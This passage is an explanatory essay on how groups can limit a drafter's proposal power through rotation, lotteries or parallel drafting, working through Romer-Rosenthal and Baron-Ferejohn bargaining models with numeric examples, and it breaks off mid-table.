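# Rotating, randomly chosen and parallel drafters as a limit on the power of whoever writes a group's text

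## What a drafter can gain, and three ways to divide the job

Proposal power is the advantage a person gains by writing the text on which others can only vote yes or no. It arises wherever a group adopts a text, such as a parliament's budget, a school district's tax proposal or a residents' association's letter. The writer needs only a text that a majority prefers, even slightly, to having none. There are usually many of those, and she can pick the one that suits her, even if most members would prefer another. Groups that want to limit this power can have members take turns writing, draw the writer by lot, or have several people write at once.

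The drafter is the person, faction or AI system that writes the text, known as the "proposer" in bargaining models and the "agenda setter" in older papers. In an up-or-down vote, members accept or reject the text without amending it. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, call this a closed rule, as opposed to an open rule, which lets members amend the text first. The reversion is what the group is left with if the text fails, such as last year's budget, no budget, or another month of meetings.

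Suppose the city wants comments on a parking scheme by Friday, and the secretary of a residents' association brings a letter to Thursday's meeting. She dislikes the scheme more than most of her neighbors do, and her letter is harsher than many of them would have written. But nobody has time to write another, so if they reject hers, the association will send nothing. Most of them prefer her letter to none, so they vote for it.

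Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the standard model of this situation in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their drafter is someone like a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. The main result is that the drafter gets more when the reversion is worse. They illustrate it with a highway department that offers to replace an old bridge. Voters will accept a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, although under standard cost-benefit analysis the old bridge's condition would not affect the right size for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a project that every one of them would prefer to be smaller.

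A machine can also do the secretary's job. In the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, the members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts candidate group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then vote on the top-ranked candidates and write critiques, which the system uses to write a revision. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the study that introduced the system, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Members have more say than with the secretary's letter, since they can choose among candidates and criticize them, but all the candidates still come from one model. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that even if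 the count is perfectly fair, voters might still feel that the candidates do not represent them. The original system kept the model from offering identical candidates but had no special mechanism for making them varied.

Letting members amend the draft limits the drafter's power to some extent, but it takes time. Britz and Gersbach show that the delay can be bad enough for every member to prefer, in advance, a closed rule, which allows only an up-or-down vote, even though that rule favors the drafter. A group may instead be able to limit the drafter's power by keeping the up-or-down vote and changing who writes.

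### Turns, lots and parallel drafts

A recognition rule decides who may draft next. Rotation gives the job to members or factions in a fixed order, while random recognition chooses the drafter by lot. Under both rules, the group has one text at a time, and whoever is writing it has a monopoly on drafting until her turn ends.

In parallel drafting, several drafters write complete texts at the same time and the group chooses among them, which breaks the monopoly itself. Thirty statements from one language model count as the work of one drafter, because any slant in the model is likely to run through all of them. Romer and Rosenthal closed their paper by leaving to later work the question of whether competition for the drafter's position would bring the result back to what the middle voter wants, or whether some of the monopoly power would survive.

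### Five members and one scale

Take five members who must settle on a number from 0 to 100. It might be the percentage of the association's savings to spend on a playground, with 30 percent already promised. The members' preferred positions are 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90. Each likes a text better the closer it comes to her own position, three votes pass a text, and the reversion is 30. A member who is indifferent between the text and the reversion votes yes. (Romer and Rosenthal use the same tie rule and call it arbitrary and unimportant. Without it, a drafter below would have to write 69 where she can now write 70.)

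The member at 50 is the median, with two colleagues on each side. Her position would beat any other number on the scale in a straight majority vote, so *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) treats it as the outcome a good voting procedure should reach. Distance from 50 is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a drafter has pulled the group.

If the member at 90 does all the drafting, she would like to write 90, but that text would get only two votes, hers and that of the member at 70. She also needs the median member's vote. The reversion is 20 below the median member's position, so the median member will accept a text as far as 20 above it, which makes 70 the highest position the drafter can get passed. At 70 the median member is indifferent and votes yes, so the text passes by three to two. The adopted text is as far from the median member's position as the reversion is, but on the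 other side.

The reversion does most of the work in this. Raise it to 40 and the same drafter can get no more than 60. Lower it to 10 and she gets her full 90. (The neat arithmetic depends on members who care only about distance. In the bridge example, where preferences are less regular, the voter whose consent the drafter needs is sometimes the median voter and sometimes not.)

A lottery could replace the permanent drafter, giving each member a one-in-five chance of drafting. The group then holds a single up-or-down vote, and if the text fails, the reversion stands. The texts that can pass are those from 30 to 70, so each drafter writes the number in that range closest to her own position. The member at 20 can do no better than the reversion.

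| Member who drafts | Result | Result's distance from the median | Drafter's own distance from the result | Her average distance when someone else drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 42.5 |

On average the result is 14 from the median, compared with 20 under the permanent drafter, an improvement of less than a third. But in three draws out of five, the result is still 20 away.

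### Expected power and realized power

Expected power is the power a member can expect before anyone knows who will draft, and realized power is what the drafter gets once she has the job. The lottery equalizes the chance of drafting but doesn't reduce the drafter's advantage. The last two columns of the table show that drafting brings the result between 17.5 and 27.5 points closer to whichever member does it.

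An equal chance to draft also does not make members equally satisfied. Over all five draws, the average distance between the result and a member's own position is 14 points for the median member and 38 for the member at 90. The members at 20, 40 and 50 do better under the lottery than under the permanent drafter. The members at 70 and 90 each end up 18 points further from the result on average. The member at 70 was not the permanent drafter, but the result used to match her position exactly.

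A group that decides only once gets one of the five possible results, never their average of 52, which looks close to ideal. The average becomes relevant if the same question comes up repeatedly. Over five decisions, rotation has every member draft once, while under a lottery with independent draws, any given member has about a one in three chance of never drafting.

### Dividing a sum and choosing a point

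A drafter has far more freedom when the text is a budget that splits a fixed sum among the members than when it is a number on a scale. Suppose the same five people are dividing 100, and if they reject the proposal, each gets 10 and the rest is lost. The drafter offers 10 to two colleagues, who are indifferent and vote yes, keeps 80, and gives the other two nothing. The drafter and those two colleagues form a minimal winning coalition, the smallest group that can pass a text, and the drafter has no reason to pay for more votes.

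If the drafter and the coalition partners are chosen at random, each member can expect 20 before the draw, an even split. After it, the shares are 80, 10, 10, 0 and 0. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, stress the same gap in the field's best-known model, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. In that model, a new drafter is drawn after every rejection. Members have equal expected payoffs, but the first drafter still gets more than half.

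How much a drafter can gain depends heavily on the kind of text. When the group is choosing a point on a scale, members who want more and members who want less hold each other in check, and the drafter always has to satisfy someone in the middle. Dividing a sum leaves no one in that position, so whatever the current division, the drafter can take from some members, give enough of it to others to make a majority, and keep the rest.

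In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) studied a permanent drafter who makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds, where the winner of each vote becomes the reversion for the next. If five members start with 20 each, she can propose 60 for herself, 20 for each of two members and nothing for the other two, and it passes. Then she proposes 100 for herself. The two members with nothing have nothing to lose, so under the tie rule they vote yes. Ali and colleagues proved that, with a sum to divide and majority rule, three rounds are enough for the drafter to get everything, even if the members foresee the later votes. On the single scale, extra rounds gain the member at 90 nothing, because once the text is at 70, no higher number gets a third vote.

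Choosing drafters at random also affects the two kinds of text differently. Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, studied groups that draw a new drafter after each rejection and whose members don't mind waiting. When the text sets a position on a scale, only texts close to the median can pass. When it divides a sum, any division can be an equilibrium. A result about one kind of text is therefore weak evidence about the other, and many real texts combine the two. According to Ali and colleagues, a drafter gains by combining them, because adding money for particular members to a policy question turns it into the kind she can control.

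### Drafters from inside and outside the group

Everyone in the lottery was a member, with a vote and a position of her own. A secretariat, a school superintendent or an AI mediator drafts for a group it does not belong to. Romer and Rosenthal found little formal difference between the two cases. A member stops at her own preferred position, while an outsider may want to go further. With a reversion of 30, the member at 90 and an outsider who wants the highest number possible both write 70. With a reversion of 0, the member writes 90, and the outsider writes 100 and passes it.

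The difference is larger for the remedies. If a lottery picks drafters from among the members and most members sit near 50, most drafts will too. A panel of outside drafters has no such tie to the group. They may have the same training or employer and share a bias, and then rotating them changes little. Five secretariats that each want the maximum will all produce 70. But a secretariat that has no stake in the matter and honestly aims for the middle does much better than the lottery, which lands on 50 only one time in five. Much therefore depends on who picks the outsider. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy an AI mediator, and whoever does so holds some of the drafter's power.

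### What each kind of evidence can measure

Formal models give exact answers to completely specified questions. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 1990) lists what must be specified: the preferences of the drafter and voters, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what. The playground example assumes an answer to each of these. A model can't show whether people vote the way it assumes.

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter can run the same committee with and without a given rule. She also knows what each participant stands to gain, because she pays them according to the text that passes. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey, explains that field data seldom allow that comparison. In the experiments it covers, drafters usually take more than other members but less than the theory predicts, so the models' figures for dividing money seem closer to an upper limit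 than a prediction.

In public institutions the stakes are real, but researchers have to infer what members wanted, and they can see a drafter's power mainly when a rule changes. Before 1987, an Oregon school district that lost its budget vote often fell back to zero or very little; from 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the safety net sharply limited the drafter's ability to use rejection as a threat, as one would expect from the five-member example when the reversion rises from 10 to 40. In Romer, Rosenthal and Munley's study of 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, the drafter's effect varied with district size. Large districts behaved more like budget-maximizing drafters, while small ones came closer to the median voter. Neither study involves a change of drafter.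 Institutions that do rotate the job tend to change the topic at the same time, which makes the drafter's share of the result harder to isolate.

A researcher can give an AI drafter the same opinions a thousand times, or give them to a different model, and compare the texts, which would be impractical with a human secretary. These tests can measure a drafter's slant more directly than any of the other methods, but they are weaker at measuring how members respond to it. The Habermas Machine assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether participants would still deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real.

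## A new drafter drawn at random after each rejection

In the playground example, the group voted once after the lottery, and if the text failed, the reversion stood. Many groups can try again. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, worked out what happens when every rejection leads to a new draw. Their model is the standard one for a group dividing money, and Eraslan and Evdokimov (2019) begin their review of the field, *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining*, with it.

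A group of n members, where n is odd, has a fixed sum, set to 1, to divide. A lottery in which every member has the same chance picks a drafter, who proposes a share for everyone, and the group votes yes or no. If a majority votes yes, the members receive those shares and the process ends. Otherwise the lottery picks again from all n members, so the same person may draft twice in a row. There is no limit on the number of rounds, and if no proposal ever passes, everyone gets nothing.

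Each rejection multiplies the value of the sum by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the sum loses a tenth of its remaining value with every failed vote, and if δ is 1, members don't mind waiting.

### The price of a vote

A member votes yes if her offer is worth at least as much to her as a rejection. After a rejection, every member again has the same chance of drafting. If the next text passes and hands out the whole sum, each member can therefore expect 1/n on average. That money would come a round later, so it is worth δ/n now, and a drafter can buy any member's vote for that amount.

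She has her own vote and needs (n−1)/2 more. She picks that many partners at random, pays each of them δ/n, gives the others nothing, and keeps

1 − δ(n−1)/(2n).

With five members and a δ of 0.9, a vote costs 0.18. Two votes cost 0.36, and the drafter keeps 0.64.

The derivation assumed that each member expects 1/n, and the resulting shares are consistent with this. Take five members who don't mind waiting. Each has a one-in-five chance of drafting and keeping 0.6, which adds 0.12 to her expected share. Four times in five someone else drafts, and half of those times she is one of the two partners and gets 0.2, which adds another 0.08. The total is 0.2, or 1/5.

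| Members | δ | Drafter's share | Partners | Each partner's share | Members with nothing | Drafter's share ÷ partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.200 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.640 | 2 | 0.180 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.556 | 4 | 0.111 | 4 | 5 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.505 | 50 | 0.0099 | 50 | 51 |

### What a second draw takes away from the drafter

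If the group draws a drafter only once and gets nothing when it rejects her text, every member will accept an offer of nothing and the drafter will keep the whole sum. Choosing her by lot doesn't change what she can take, because rejecting her text leaves the members as badly off as it would under a permanent drafter.

If a rejection triggers a new draw, every member has a chance of becoming the next drafter, which works like a better reversion. In the earlier example of five people dividing 100, a rejection left each of them with 10, and the drafter kept 80. With a redraw and a δ of 0.5, a rejection destroys half the value and each member expects a fifth of the remaining 50, so the drafter again keeps 80. The less value is lost by waiting, the less she can keep, but in a group of five her share never falls below 60 percent, since δ can't go above 1.

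This also means the drafter has the most power when the group is in a hurry. If the residents' association has to send its letter by Friday, a rule allowing a new drafter next week is of little use.

One redraw is enough for the full effect. If there are only two rounds, whoever drafts in the second can take the whole sum, but in the first round nobody knows who that will be. Each member has a 1/n chance of being that drafter, so the first drafter again has to offer a member δ/n of the sum to win her vote. Kim (2019), in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, points out that a five-round game matches an endless one in the same way. In theory, a group with time for one more meeting is therefore as well protected as one that could meet forever, provided all its members have the same chance of drafting.

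With a permanent drafter, the extra rounds don't help the other members. Suppose they expected her to give them some total amount in the next round. Since they would rather not wait, she could win the votes she needs by offering less than that today. But the next round will be just like this one, so she would offer less then too, and their expectation would be too high. The only expectation that can be correct is zero, so she keeps everything. Ali and colleagues attribute this less to her permanence than to everyone knowing who will draft next, which they would also know under a published rota.

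Redrawing the drafter after each rejection reduces the drafter's share, compared with a permanent drafter's, by a third of the sum in a group of three and by 40 percent of the sum in a group of five. In a very large group the reduction is almost half the sum, which is the upper limit.

### Why nearly half the members get nothing

The drafter still pays only the members she needs for a minimal winning coalition, so in a group of 101, 50 get nothing. The lottery spreads the risk of being left out evenly, but it doesn't change how many members are left out.

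The drafter's share falls as more votes are required. According to the general formula in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, a drafter who needs q votes in total keeps 1 − (q−1)δ/n. Among five members who don't mind waiting (δ = 1), that is 0.6 if three votes pass a text, 0.4 if it takes four, and 0.2 if it takes all five. So in this model, a redraw removes her advantage completely under unanimity but leaves her with three times an equal share under majority rule.

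In a larger group, the drafter keeps a smaller share of the sum but has a greater advantage over each partner. If waiting does not reduce the sum's value (δ = 1), the drafter gives up a third of it for votes in a group of three and almost half in a very large group. One partner receives all of that money in a group of three, while fifty partners split it in a group of 101. As the group grows, the drafter's share falls from two thirds towards one half and each partner's share falls from one third towards zero. The drafter gets (n+1)/2 times as much as a partner, so judging fairness by the drafter's share alone would wrongly favour the larger group.

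### Why the first text passes

A drafter whose text fails returns to the lottery with everyone else, where she can expect δ/n. If her text passes, she gets more than half the sum. She therefore offers her partners just enough to get their votes. They are indifferent at that amount, but if they threatened to vote no, a tiny increase would win their votes. The first text therefore passes, and there is no second draw.

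In theory, the threat of a redraw is enough to restrain the drafter, so the group loses no time. Britz and Gersbach showed that open amendment, the other remedy, usually does cause delay. But the prediction of no delay from redraws assumes that the drafter knows exactly what each member would accept. A real drafter who guesses too low will lose the vote, and the redraw will then delay the group.

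### Unequal chances of drafting

The lottery can be unequal. A parliament might give larger parties more tickets, or a chair might tend to call on senior members. *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* (Lee and Sethi, 2023) describes a case, first noted by Baron and Ferejohn, in which better odds hurt the favored members rather than help them.

Suppose there are three members and at most two rounds, members lose nothing by waiting, and their chances of drafting are 36, 33 and 31 percent in both rounds. Whoever drafts in the second round takes everything, so if the first draft is rejected, each member expects a share equal to her chance of drafting (0.36, 0.33 or 0.31). She will vote for a first draft that gives her at least that much. The first drafter needs only one other vote, so she offers that share to whichever of the other two members expects less.

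| Chance of drafting | Keeps if she drafts first | Who would choose her as a partner | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.69 | Nobody | 0.248 |
| 33% | 0.69 | The member with 31% | 0.330 |
| 31% | 0.67 | Both of the others | 0.422 |

The member most likely to draft can expect to get the least. Because her chance is a few percentage points higher, she would demand the most in return for her vote, so neither of the other two ever seeks it, and she gets something only if she drafts.

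The reversal depends on having a last round. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that in the endless version, if members are equally patient, a higher chance of drafting never lowers a member's expected share. This is because the share a member will accept for her vote now depends on everything she can expect, including how often others will choose her as a partner. If nobody chooses her, she expects less and accepts a smaller share, so drafters start choosing her again.

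When the three members' chances of drafting are 36, 33 and 31 percent, this adjustment fully offsets the difference, and each member expects exactly one third. The favored member drafts more often but is a partner less often (about 28 percent of the time when members lose almost nothing by waiting, against 34 and 38 percent for the others). A slightly unfair lottery therefore does no harm here, but for the same reason a group can't help a disadvantaged member much by slightly raising her chance of drafting.

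Real groups often have deadlines, so the difference between the two versions matters. Ali and colleagues cite a result by Peter Norman that, except in special cases, the solution for a long game with a known end does not approach the solution for the endless game. One special case is a group whose members are equally likely to be drawn and equally patient. The endless model may be a poor guide for a group whose members differ in these ways and know the date of their last meeting.

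The endless version also produces odd results. Montero's (2023) chapter *Bargaining in Legislatures: A New Donation Paradox* shows that a party can be better off after giving another party part of its chance of proposing, even if that party never includes the donor in its own proposals. Lee and Sethi explain that the donor will accept a smaller share after the gift, so other parties include it in winning coalitions more often.

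### No second turn until everyone has had one

In the standard model, a drafter whose text has just failed is as likely as anyone else to draft the next one. Kim studied a lottery in which that drafter has to sit out until every other member has had a turn. This is close to rotation, except that nobody knows the order in advance.

His example with three members shows how this changes the share a drafter must offer for a vote. The reasoning starts with the third round and assumes that members lose nothing by waiting. Everyone goes back into the pool after that round, so the third drafter would have to offer the usual one third for a vote and would keep two thirds.

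In the second round, the member who drafted first will accept the smallest share in return for her vote. She can't draft in the third round, and the best she can hope for is that the third drafter will choose her as a partner. She has a one-half chance of being chosen and receiving 1/3, so her expected share is 1/6. The second drafter therefore offers her 1/6 and keeps 5/6, and the member who has not yet drafted gets nothing.

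In the first round, each of the two members who are not drafting has a one-half chance of becoming the second drafter if the draft is rejected. She would get 5/6 as the second drafter and nothing otherwise, so the first drafter must offer one of them 5/12 to win her vote. The first drafter keeps 7/12, or 0.583, compared with 0.667 in the standard model.

Kim's general formula gives the first drafter 0.533 of the sum in a group of five, compared with 0.6 in the standard model. The figures are 0.508 and 0.556 with nine members, and 0.500 and 0.505 with 101. These reductions are small relative to the drafter's share but can be large relative to an ordinary member's. In a group of 19 that needs 12 votes to pass a text, the drafter loses 0.028 of the sum, which is more than half the average member's share.

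The rule helps because a rejection weakens the drafter and strengthens everyone else. The others have a better chance of drafting next, and whichever of them does so can win the failed drafter's vote with a small concession. The failed drafter does badly for the rest of the cycle even if nobody holds a grudge against her.

How the process ends also matters a lot here. *One Bite at the Apple* (Kim 2017, earlier version) considers a game in which a failed drafter never gets a second turn. Under majority rule, the first drafter keeps 1 − δ/2, regardless of the size of the group. Under unanimity she keeps 1 − δ, so she gets less than anyone else if members are patient enough, and nothing if they don't mind waiting at all. For three members who don't mind waiting, adding one more round in which everyone is eligible again changes that result to an equal split.

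### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that members use stationary strategies, meaning they act the same way whenever they face the same situation, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. According to class notes on the original article, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), without this assumption any division can be an equilibrium (an outcome from which no member can gain by changing strategy alone) if n, the number of members, is at least five and δ is above (n+2)/(2(n−1)) but below 1. For five members the threshold is 0.875. The table uses a δ of 0.9, so without the assumption the drafter's 0.64 is only one of many possible results.

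Members can sustain an equal split, for instance, by punishing anyone who proposes something else. A majority votes down the proposer's text, and the next drafter gives her nothing and rewards those who voted no. The same threats could also sustain a division that gives one member everything. Economists usually set these equilibria aside, partly because they require members to keep track of who did what. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* cites an argument by Baron and Ehud Kalai that the stationary equilibrium is the simplest and therefore the most likely. That seems reasonable for a large assembly with changing membership, but it is less convincing for five neighbors who have served on the same committee for ten years and remember who was greedy last time.

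Another assumption is that members care only about their own shares. In *Legislative Bargaining and Partisan Delegation*, Choate, Weymark and Wiseman (2018) changed this for two of three members, who are allies and value part of each other's share. Suppose each ally values the other's share at half of her own. By their formula, if δ is below 0.8, an ally who drafts keeps the whole sum and the other votes for it, because her friend's win is worth more to her than another draw. At a δ of 0.75, the redraw therefore doesn't limit an ally who drafts, whereas a drafter in a group of three without the alliance would have to give up a quarter of the sum. This is a serious problem for any group with factions, because the members whose votes the drafter needs may be happy to let her win.

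Other departures from selfishness work against the drafter. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that first drafters in the laboratory took less than the theory predicts, partly because voters gave more weight to fairness as the bargaining became more complicated.

The sum in the model is also fixed and consists only of private money. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, let the group spend some of it on things that benefit everyone. If members value these enough compared with private money, the drafter proposes to spend everything on them and gains no more than the others do. If members value them strongly but not that much, she can exploit her partners' wish for collective spending by providing less of it and directing more private money to herself.

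The total may also depend on who joins the coalition, as when a government works better with certain ministers in it. For a fixed sum, the stationary solution gives each member a single expected share, even if members differ in patience and in their chances of drafting. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, shows that expected shares may not be unique when the total varies. In one of his examples, a member whose participation lowers the total sometimes passes up her turn to draft. The more often she passes, the more the others can expect to get, so she would have to offer them more for their votes and has more reason to pass. The same group under the same rules can then have several equilibria, and the prediction of immediate agreement no longer holds.

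## Published rotas and last-minute draws

A redraw restrains the drafter only because the people whose votes she needs might draft next. If the group holds the same lottery a round early and announces the winner, everyone still has an equal chance of drafting in the long run. But all but one of the members now know at today's vote that someone else will write the next text, so the drafter can win their votes with much smaller concessions.

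In their 2019 article on predictability, Ali and colleagues worked out how much the present drafter gains when members can rule out some people as the next drafter. Suppose a text needs q votes to pass, where q is less than the size of the group. If members can rule out at least q people at every turn, the present drafter takes the whole sum. A published rota in a group of five under majority rule meets this condition, because a text needs three votes and the rota always rules out four people. The result holds even if everyone drafts equally often, or if the present drafter may not draft again for years.

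Over five equal budgets, a rota would therefore give each member everything once and nothing four times. The even totals may satisfy a group that divides the same sum every month, but the arrangement is bad for a group that decides once, especially if its members dislike gambling. In a 2016 presentation by Ali and colleagues, three patient members each value a share at its square root, so the first few dollars matter most. Before the first drafter is known, each member's expected value is about 0.45 if later drafters stay unknown, but only 0.33 if the group names them a round ahead.

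### The proof

The short version of the proof is for majority rule and members who are all alike. Let λ (lambda) be the smallest share that any drafter keeps in equilibrium. Today's drafter needs (n−1)/2 partners, and she picks them from the people who can't draft next. If they reject her text, the next drafter will keep at least λ, so together they can expect at most 1 − λ. That is worth δ(1 − λ) today, where δ is again the value that remains after a round's delay. She can buy all the votes she needs for that amount, so she keeps at least

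1 − δ(1 − λ).

This is true of every drafter, including the one who keeps the least, so λ ≥ 1 − δ + δλ. Rearranging gives λ(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − δ, and since δ is below 1, λ must be 1.

Suppose a group has five members, δ is 0.9, and the members believe that drafters keep at least 0.6. Two partners who can't draft next then expect at most 0.4 between them, worth 0.36 today, so the drafter can keep 0.64. Since the next drafter can work this out too, the partners should expect at most 0.36, and today's drafter can keep 0.676. Repeating this reasoning raises the drafter's share towards 1. With a late draw, the share stays at 0.64.

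The full theorem also covers members who differ in patience or in their chances of drafting. Suppose the first drafter had to pay someone 0.1. She would do that only if she couldn't get enough votes for less. Since q people are ruled out as the next drafter, at least one of them must also demand 0.1 or more. That person won't draft next, so she must expect the next drafter to offer her at least 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The next drafter would pay that much only if someone else expected still more in the round after. By the 22nd round, someone would have to expect more than the entire sum.

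As with the ordinary lottery, the endless version assumes that members ignore past offers and votes. If there is a known last round, the theorem gives the same answer without that assumption.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing a dollar by majority vote and lose nothing by waiting. Alice drafts first, then Bob, then Carol, and if the group rejects all three drafts, nobody gets anything. This three-person case is easier to follow backward from Carol's draft.

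In the third round, Carol can keep the dollar, because the others would get nothing by refusing. In the second round, Bob needs one vote besides his own. Alice expects nothing from Carol, so she will vote for a text that gives her nothing (or a penny, if she would otherwise refuse), and Bob can keep the dollar. In the first round, Alice also needs one vote. Carol will vote for Alice's text because Bob would leave her with nothing in the second round, so Alice keeps the dollar.

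Agranov and colleagues show that a decent reversion usually doesn't prevent this. Say that after three failures Alice gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40. In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, since it is cheaper than Bob's, and keep 80. In the second, Bob would also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, since Carol would want 80. Carol would therefore get nothing if Alice's text failed, so Alice can again take the whole dollar. Carol has the last turn and the best fallback, but she is the weakest of the three when Alice drafts, because her strong position in the third round makes Bob leave her out in the second.

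Ali and colleagues prove something similar for larger groups under majority rule. If there are at least seven members and three rounds, and everyone knows the next drafter, the first one takes everything even though a final rejection would leave each member with something. (No two members may have the same fallback, and every bare majority must have something to gain from a deal.)

This works only if Carol sees that she is weak and Alice trusts her to see it, which is a lot to expect. In Agranov and colleagues' three-round laboratory games, the first drafter did not get a larger share when the players knew the order.

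Bob could also spoil Alice's plan if he could bind himself in advance to propose equal thirds. Carol would then refuse anything less than a third from Alice. Alice could keep at most two thirds, which is what she would get with a late draw. A mere promise from Bob would not be enough, because once it was his turn, he would rather take the dollar.

### A shortlist can be enough

The effect can appear even if the group doesn't name the next drafter in advance. In the 2014 version of their paper, Ali and colleagues consider a group that announces a list of nominees one round ahead and then draws the drafter from it. Under majority rule, the present drafter takes everything if the list has no more than (n−1)/2 names.

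For five neighbors, that means two names. Suppose the association announces that either Dana or Eli will draft next. The other three know they won't. The current drafter can find two partners among those three, even if she is one of them. Her partners vote for a text that gives them nothing, because a rejection would pass the whole sum to Dana or Eli. In the model, announcing the two finalists raises the current drafter's share from 60 percent to 100.

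Longer lists do less damage. With three members and a list of two, exactly one person knows she won't draft next. Let s be the drafter's average share when members hardly mind waiting. The person who is off the list can expect half of what the next drafter gives away, or (1 − s)/2. Each person on it has an even chance of drafting, and so can expect (1 + s)/4. Two times out of three, the present drafter is on the list herself and can buy the cheap vote. One time out of three she is the person left off, and has to buy an expensive one. So

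s = 1 − (2/3)(1 − s)/2 − (1/3)(1 + s)/4,

which gives s = 7/9, or 0.778. That lies between 2/3 with no information and 1 with full information. The average hides a wide gap, since she keeps 8/9 if she is on the list and 5/9 if she isn't.

The general formula in the published article gives the rest of this table, again for majority rule and members who hardly mind waiting.

| People ruled out as next drafter | Drafter's average share, three members | Drafter's average share, five members |
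|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 3 | – | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 |

Most of the harm comes from ruling out the last few names. In a very large group, the drafter keeps 0.5 if no members are ruled out as the next drafter, 0.6 if a quarter are, 0.75 if two fifths are, and everything once half are. A group that can't avoid revealing some information can still gain a lot by keeping the list of possible next drafters long.

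The list does have to be long in substance, though. If three of the five members each have a 1 percent chance of drafting next, nobody is strictly ruled out, but with a δ of 0.9 the drafter still keeps at least 83 percent. (The guarantee weakens as members become more patient, because a small chance of a large prize is then worth waiting for.)

### Unanimity and vetoes

The drafter can exploit people who won't draft next only if she can leave out the person who will. Unanimity takes that away. Let x be the share that a drafter keeps when Alice, Bob and Carol rotate forever and all three must agree. If Bob rejects Alice's text, he drafts next and gets x, so Alice must offer him δx. Carol would get δx from Bob, and that is worth δ²x to her today. The three shares add up to 1, so

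x = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

With a δ of 0.9, Alice gets 0.37, Bob 0.33 and Carol 0.30. If waiting barely reduces the value of what they divide, each gets about a third. Under majority rule with the same rota, Alice gets everything.

Under a published rota, raising the voting threshold doesn't reduce the drafter's share unless the rule becomes unanimity. If a text needs four votes out of five, the rota still rules out four people as the next drafter, and the current drafter takes the whole sum. If the next drafter were instead drawn at the last minute, the same four-fifths rule would limit her to 40 percent.

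Giving a few members vetoes protects only those members. If two of five members have vetoes, the group announces each drafter a round ahead, and members lose little by waiting, the two split nearly the whole sum no matter who drafts. Even a unanimity rule can fail to protect members if the group punishes them for saying no. The 2019 article cites Debraj Ray's result that the first drafter can take everything under unanimity when the first person to reject a text is barred from drafting the next one.

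### Chairs, parties and contests

In many groups without a rota, a chair decides who drafts next. If the members know her favorites, they can predict her choice, and the present drafter can take everything as if the group had published her choice. This is true even if the chair wants an equal division. She can choose which member gets the sum, but she can't get it shared unless the members are unsure whom she will pick.

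Choosing chairs at random doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each of five members, as chair, would choose the drafter only from two allies, and the group announces its next chair a round early. Three members then know they won't draft next, which is enough to keep the random choice from helping.

Party rotation has the same weakness. Suppose nine members belong to parties of four, three and two. The parties draft in a fixed order, and a lottery picks the drafter within each party. Even when the party of four is next, the other five members cannot be the next drafter, and five votes are enough to pass a text. The lottery within the party makes no difference if members care only about their own shares. Ali and colleagues note that in parliamentary systems, talks to form a government often move from party to party in order of size.

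Members might instead compete for the job, by lobbying or by doing favors. If everyone can foresee who will win the next contest, the present drafter again takes everything. An uncertain winner prevents this, but competing uses up effort. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, study a model in which effort raises a member's chance of drafting, and members compete again after each rejection. In the simplest case, a member's chance equals her share of everyone's effort. For five equal members who decide by majority and hardly mind waiting, the equations give a total effort worth two thirds of the sum they are dividing. Under unanimity the total is zero, because the drafter ends up with no more than anyone else.

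Whether that effort is wasted depends on what it consists of. Fu and colleagues consider party activists and executives whose work benefits the organization, and find that a designer who values such work should let the winner decide alone. A residents' association that wants a fair letter has the opposite aim, which is to discourage members from competing to draft it.

### When the text sets a position

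The theorem is about money, and in the 2014 paper Ali and colleagues conjecture that it fails when members instead choose a point on a single scale and each has a preferred position, because the result can't be far from the median even if everyone knows who drafts next.

The playground example, with members at 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 and a reversion of 30, supports this. Now allow two rounds, and let the member at 90 draft first. If the group draws the second drafter after the first vote, the median member expects the second round to land 14 away from her on average, so she accepts anything up to 64. If the group announces the second drafter beforehand, the result depends on the name:

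| Announced second drafter | Result of the second round | What the member at 90 can pass first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 |
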